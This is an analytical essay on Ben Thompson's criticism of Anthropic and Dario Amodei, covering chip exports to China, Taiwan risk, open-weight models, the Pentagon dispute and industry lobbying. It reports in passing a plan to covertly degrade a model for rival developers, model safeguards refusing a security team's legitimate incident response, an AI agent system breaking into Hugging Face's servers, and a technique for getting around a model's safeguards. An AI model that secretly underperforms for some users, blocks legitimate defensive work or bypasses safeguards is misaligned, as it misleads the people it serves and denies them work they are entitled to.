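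Thompson expected Chinese companies to choose the best chips if they could get them. He wrote that Huawei's founder might tell Xi Jinping that the company didn't need outside manufacturers, but that its "revealed preference" would be for TSMC. The 2 million orders suggest he was right about the companies. But Beijing decides both what the companies may buy and whether to attack Taiwan. If Beijing is determined to avoid relying on foreign chips, selling them to China will do little to protect Taiwan.

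Beijing also has good reason to be wary, since the US has already cut off ZTE, Huawei and buyers of the H800, and could cut off new customers just as easily. Thompson predicted in 2018 that the action against ZTE would push China to invest in its own chips. The H200 was only a partial test of his proposal, because it was an older chip and Huawei still couldn't use TSMC. But after eight years of restrictions, China may no longer accept the dependence he wants to restore.

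Another objection is that TSMC may matter much less to China's decision than Thompson suggests. An attack could start a war with the US and would endanger China's trade with both the US and Taiwan. Thompson lists these economic ties among the reasons for the long peace. If W is already very large, a change in V makes little difference. Thompson's best answer is that A could be very large too. A government that expected to become permanently weaker militarily might accept losses that would otherwise deter it. That answer depends on Amodei being right about how powerful AI will become and on Beijing believing him.

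The most serious drawback of selling China chips is that more computing power would also strengthen its military. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that China's military uses the same computing power that is sold there for civilian use, according to a June 2026 article republished by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Sales could be large compared with what China makes itself. Feith cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the US in 2026. Based on the figures in his testimony, that is equivalent to at most about 140,000 B300s.

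Thompson accepts that his policy would help China's military but doesn't consider what that means for Taiwan. If Chinese forces become better at fighting, China would lose less in a war, and W would fall. By his own account, China already gains by waiting. Selling China chips might give it less reason to attack now and make it more able to win later, so his policy is safe only if the US uses the delay to build factories at home.

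### Amodei's replies

Amodei has answered a related argument that Nvidia often makes. Jensen Huang told two congressional committees in December 2026 that restricting American suppliers could give Huawei a protected market to grow in. When ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider raised a similar point in 2025, Amodei agreed that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years. But he expected the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest, so he considered the longer timescale "almost irrelevant".

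At Davos, Amodei questioned whether selling American hardware abroad increases American influence. He argued that spreading US technology may have made sense for telecoms equipment, but that AI has far greater strategic consequences, according to Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security*. This is his closest known reply to the idea of keeping China dependent, but it concerns dependence on American technology and doesn't address the danger to TSMC. Taiwan did not come up in the ChinaTalk interview. Thompson acknowledges, according to TBPN Digest, that Amodei has said a conflict over Taiwan would slow AI adoption, but he considers that a grossly inadequate treatment of the risk.

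Amodei's plan to rent AI to China could be the start of a better answer. If Chinese hospitals and companies relied on American models running on TSMC chips, a strike on TSMC would also cut China off from those services. V would rise without the US exporting any chips to China. But China would have to trust the US to keep the service running, and because American companies would block military uses, Beijing would still face the military disadvantage that Thompson thinks could provoke an attack.

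## How Thompson judges Anthropic's policy stance beside other companies'

Thompson's complaint that Amodei ignores Taiwan is part of his older distrust of AI companies that ask for regulation. He first directed that distrust mainly at OpenAI.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

In Stratechery's *DeepSeek FAQ*, Thompson joked that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was OpenAI's greatest crime, ahead of its confusing model names. He quoted his earlier argument that because regulation protects established companies, it was suspicious that the companies with an early lead in AI were also the most eager to alarm Washington about it. He said the argument was about OpenAI specifically and the San Francisco AI community generally.

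Thompson also discussed OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold the full version of GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text. Six years later, anyone could download a far better model from DeepSeek, and Thompson called OpenAI's reasoning arrogant and futile. He didn't mention that Amodei had led GPT-2's development.

In the *FAQ*, Thompson discussed Anthropic only as a business and called it "probably the biggest loser of the weekend". He wrote that few people outside San Francisco used Claude. Anthropic did better at selling other companies access to its models, but he thought that business was the most exposed to falling prices.

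By March 2026, Anthropic was Thompson's main target. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he wrote that he did not trust Amodei's judgment on national security or AI security. He cited Amodei's support for chip controls, his opposition to open models and his part in the Biden order. He now called Amodei and Anthropic "major drivers" of that order. He thought these positions showed a company determined to be "the one winner with all of the power" that gave little thought to how others would react. The reaction to chip controls he had in mind was a Chinese attack on TSMC.

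The Biden order fits this pattern badly. Its main requirement for AI companies was that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government, which burdened Anthropic and its biggest rivals more than small newcomers. Thompson's column also gives no evidence of who influenced the order, and a year earlier he had blamed OpenAI for it. His case is strongest on open models. The chip controls fit better than the order does, but Amodei wants the US and its allies to win, and that group would include all of Anthropic's American competitors.

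### Thompson's case for open models

Thompson first argues that if all AI systems were closed, their owners would have unimaginable power. He suspects that Amodei wants this power for himself. Thompson would rather the US government had it.

Anthropic gave Thompson a good example in June 2026, when it launched its Fable 5 model and said it would secretly make the model less useful to people developing rival frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A company can't secretly alter a model that customers run on their own machines. After objections, Anthropic agreed to pass such requests openly to an older model instead, as Thompson recounts in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*.

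But open weights spread power less widely than they seem to. Large models are expensive to run, so much of the power would stay with whoever owned the chips. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, published in Stratechery in July 2026, Thompson himself doubts that Chinese models are cheaper to run than the leading American ones.

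Thompson also argues that a few responsible companies can't guarantee safety, because everyone else has strong reasons to build AI too. Events have mostly proved him right. Within days of Moonshot launching K3, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 Max and said it would publish that model's weights as well. Amodei could reply that a temporary lead is still useful, since his plan to spend part of a two-year lead on safety assumes that China will catch up. Thompson also accepts that distillation gives Chinese companies a big advantage, so closed American models are helping to produce open Chinese ones.

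His last argument is that the best defense against AI is more AI. In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. The company's security team asked American models for help, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. So the team used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, to analyze more than 17,000 log entries.

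This is strong evidence about cybersecurity, where defenders can use AI to find and fix the same flaws that attackers exploit. It is weaker evidence about biological weapons, which Amodei also worries about, because people can't repair their bodies the way they patch software. Giving trusted defenders fuller access to closed models would also have helped Hugging Face, and Thompson asked the government to allow this. But Hugging Face also wanted a model on its own servers to keep the attackers' data and any exposed passwords in-house.

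Thompson's case for openness also fits poorly with his use of the nuclear comparison. If AI will be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, publishing the weights of the best models would arm North Korea along with everyone else. He told the technology show TBPN that software is much harder to track than nuclear material. That is a good reason to expect controls on models to fail, but it doesn't show that the world will be safe without them.

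By July 2026 Thompson had turned his case into a proposal that Congress declare that collecting data to train models is fair use, and bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least by American companies. American companies that made open models had to obey the frontier companies' terms, which forbade distillation, so some trained their models on Chinese ones that had themselves been trained on American ones. Under the proposal, Anthropic would lose a legal protection for its most valuable product, but Thompson thought the leading companies would prosper anyway because they had the best models and low running costs.

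### Anthropic's position on open weights

Thompson calls Amodei and Anthropic "vocal opponents of open source models". Amodei took a milder position on ChinaTalk in February 2025, saying that open models were fine up to a certain scale and that he had told the Senate the same in 2023. He doesn't want China to get very powerful models, whether by theft or because a company published them, but he sees no problem with China getting less powerful ones either way.

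Amodei also considered openness mostly "a red herring" in business. He estimated that a model's strength accounts for 80% to 90% of its importance as a competitor, and he saw little sign that customers preferred a model because its weights were open.

Amodei did not say in the interview where the limit should be. Since the dispute is about the most powerful models, Thompson is right that Amodei would keep many of the important ones closed, but wrong if he means that Amodei objects to open models in general.

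### The Pentagon dispute

Thompson used Amodei's comparison of chip sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea to argue against Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. If a private company had invented nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, Thompson wrote, the US would have good reason to destroy the company. He concluded that if AI is heading for that level of power, Anthropic must leave decisions about its use to Congress and the president; otherwise the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei. He shared Anthropic's worry about surveillance but wanted Congress to address it with new laws.

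The journalist Nilay Patel called Thompson's column "a full-throated case for fascism". Gruber quoted that remark but disagreed, and read the column as a case against letting corporate executives set defense policy. Thompson told TBPN that he had been predicting what governments do, not endorsing it, and that he wished he had said so in the article. He also regretted "putting this all on Anthropic".

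Thompson's defense is only partly convincing. He says in the column that he doesn't want Anthropic destroyed, but he also tells the company to change course and says an elected government should make these decisions. His argument would apply equally to OpenAI or Google if they refused the military's terms.

He was more generous about chips in the same interview. He called opposition to selling them to China "a totally legitimate" position and said he could argue for it himself, but he complained that Amodei was absolutist about it.

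### What the companies asked for

American technology companies argued over chip exports throughout 2025, at first mainly over the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued that January. The rule divided the world into three tiers. According to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*, about 150 countries in the middle tier faced limits on how many advanced chips they could buy. China was among roughly two dozen countries in the bottom tier, where the existing strict controls stayed in place. Much of the argument was therefore about chips for middle-tier countries such as India and Poland.

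Anthropic supported the rule and, in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), called export controls essential to national security and prosperity. It wanted a lower threshold for exports to the middle tier, tighter rules against smuggling and more money for enforcement, according to Times of Ahmedabad (2025).

The other companies wanted different things:

- Nvidia opposed the rule. It answered Anthropic's proposals by accusing the company of telling tall tales about smuggling, more than a year before Huang told the Senate that he believed smuggling was happening.
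- Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to drop the limits on the middle tier but keep the rule's security standards.
- Google told the White House, which was consulting companies on its AI Action Plan, that the rule put too heavy a burden on American cloud providers.
- OpenAI used the same consultation to suggest keeping the three tiers but letting more countries into the top one. It would have kept China in the bottom tier.
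- Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, concentrated on defending open models.

Anthropic (2025) also responded to the consultation, asking for stronger chip controls. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* contrasted this stance with those of Microsoft and Nvidia. The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule in May. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that any replacement should keep some form of country tiers, so Anthropic's general approach had support from outside the industry. When the Action Plan came out in July, Anthropic welcomed much of it but wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that strict export controls were still crucial.

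The companies split differently over selling chips to China itself. Nvidia welcomed the H200 decision, which would let it sell there again. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in August 2025 that he doubted chip controls would work. But that November, the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Amazon backed a bill that would have made chipmakers offer their products to American customers before selling them to China.

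Other companies also wanted to limit China's access to chips, but Anthropic differed from them in asking for stricter limits on the middle tier. Amodei also seems to have been the only head of a leading AI company to attack the H200 sales so publicly.

Most of these positions suited the company that held them. Nvidia sells chips, and Microsoft and Google rent out computing power from data centers around the world. Anthropic buys chips and sells access to closed models. Thompson's suspicion of convenient arguments could apply to any of them, but in *Anthropic and Alignment* he doesn't apply it to Nvidia, which would benefit directly from the chip sales he favors.

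Thompson's co-host, Andrew Sharp, did criticize Nvidia after Huang briefly left the company in November 2026. In an article that Thompson and Sharp (2026) recommended to readers in *2026.46*, Sharp accused Huang of "substituting his own judgment for that of the U.S. government", which is very close to Thompson's criticism of Amodei.

### Whether the stance helped Anthropic

Anthropic has a commercial interest in restraining Chinese AI companies. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic has solved alignment* (2026). With fewer chips, these companies are less able to compete with Anthropic. Chip controls also leave more chips for American buyers during a shortage.

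But Anthropic has also lost business because of its position on China. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese companies, and Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. His DeepSeek essay also damaged Anthropic's reputation. GenAI Assembling's *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?* reported that many Chinese AI practitioners said publicly that they had lost respect for Amodei and his company, and likened the essay to a declaration of war. Amodei wrote in the essay that he did not see DeepSeek as an adversary, and he called its staff "smart, curious researchers".

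The quarrel with Nvidia seems to have done little lasting harm, since Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

Thompson's prediction that Anthropic would be the biggest loser has held up poorly. In a summary on Stratechery's *Department of Defense/War* page, he described its business with large companies in 2026 as "reaching escape velocity". In November he noted that the company's stock-market filing showed very high profit margins on running its models. He had expected those margins to disappear. He credits this mostly to demand for the best models and a shortage of computing power. The chip controls may have helped slightly, but they can't explain much of Anthropic's success.

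### Thompson's later view of Anthropic's motives

By June 2026, Thompson no longer thought Anthropic was merely using safety as an excuse. In a subscriber update quoted in Reece (2026), he contrasted two views of Anthropic's restrictions on Fable. As a business analyst, he saw "a hard-nosed but understandable business decision to cut off would-be competitors", while the company's employees and supporters saw a regrettable safety measure.

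A few days later, in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, he wrote that the company believes its own explanations. He thought this belief made them work so well, because it let researchers feel they were protecting humanity while also helping the business. He compared Anthropic to Apple, which presents self-serving decisions as good for its users and is often right. He respected this conviction but also feared it, since people who are sure of their good intentions can justify almost anything.

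This is a fairer account than the one Thompson gave in March, but he goes too far when he says every policy change that follows from Anthropic's mission "happens to be great for business". The Pentagon dispute is a clear counterexample, since he himself wrote that the government's threatened ban on doing business with Anthropic would "decimate" the company if carried out in full.

Amodei's explanation to ChinaTalk also answers part of the charge that he ignores how others will react. He expects the US and China to race by default. He said Congress can bind all American AI companies with a single law, but nobody can bind two rival powers that way. He described their situation as "Hobbesian international anarchy". He preferred slowing China down to speeding up American development, because faster development would leave less time for safety.

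This is much closer to Thompson's worldview than *Anthropic and Alignment* suggests. Amodei also said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, which suggests he cares about more than winning. Thompson could fairly reply that recognizing a race is different from working out what the losing side might do.

Thompson has since criticized the government more sharply too. In June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 because of a technique for getting around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone. Thompson wrote that the administration was "very likely wrong", though he still held Anthropic responsible for the outcome. In July, he called the government's response panicked and said it had strengthened Anthropic's worst tendency, its belief that only it can be trusted with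 powerful AI.

Thompson still worries that regulation will protect the leading companies. After the Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, he predicted that they would be more likely to pass laws favoring the frontier companies and that open models could suffer.
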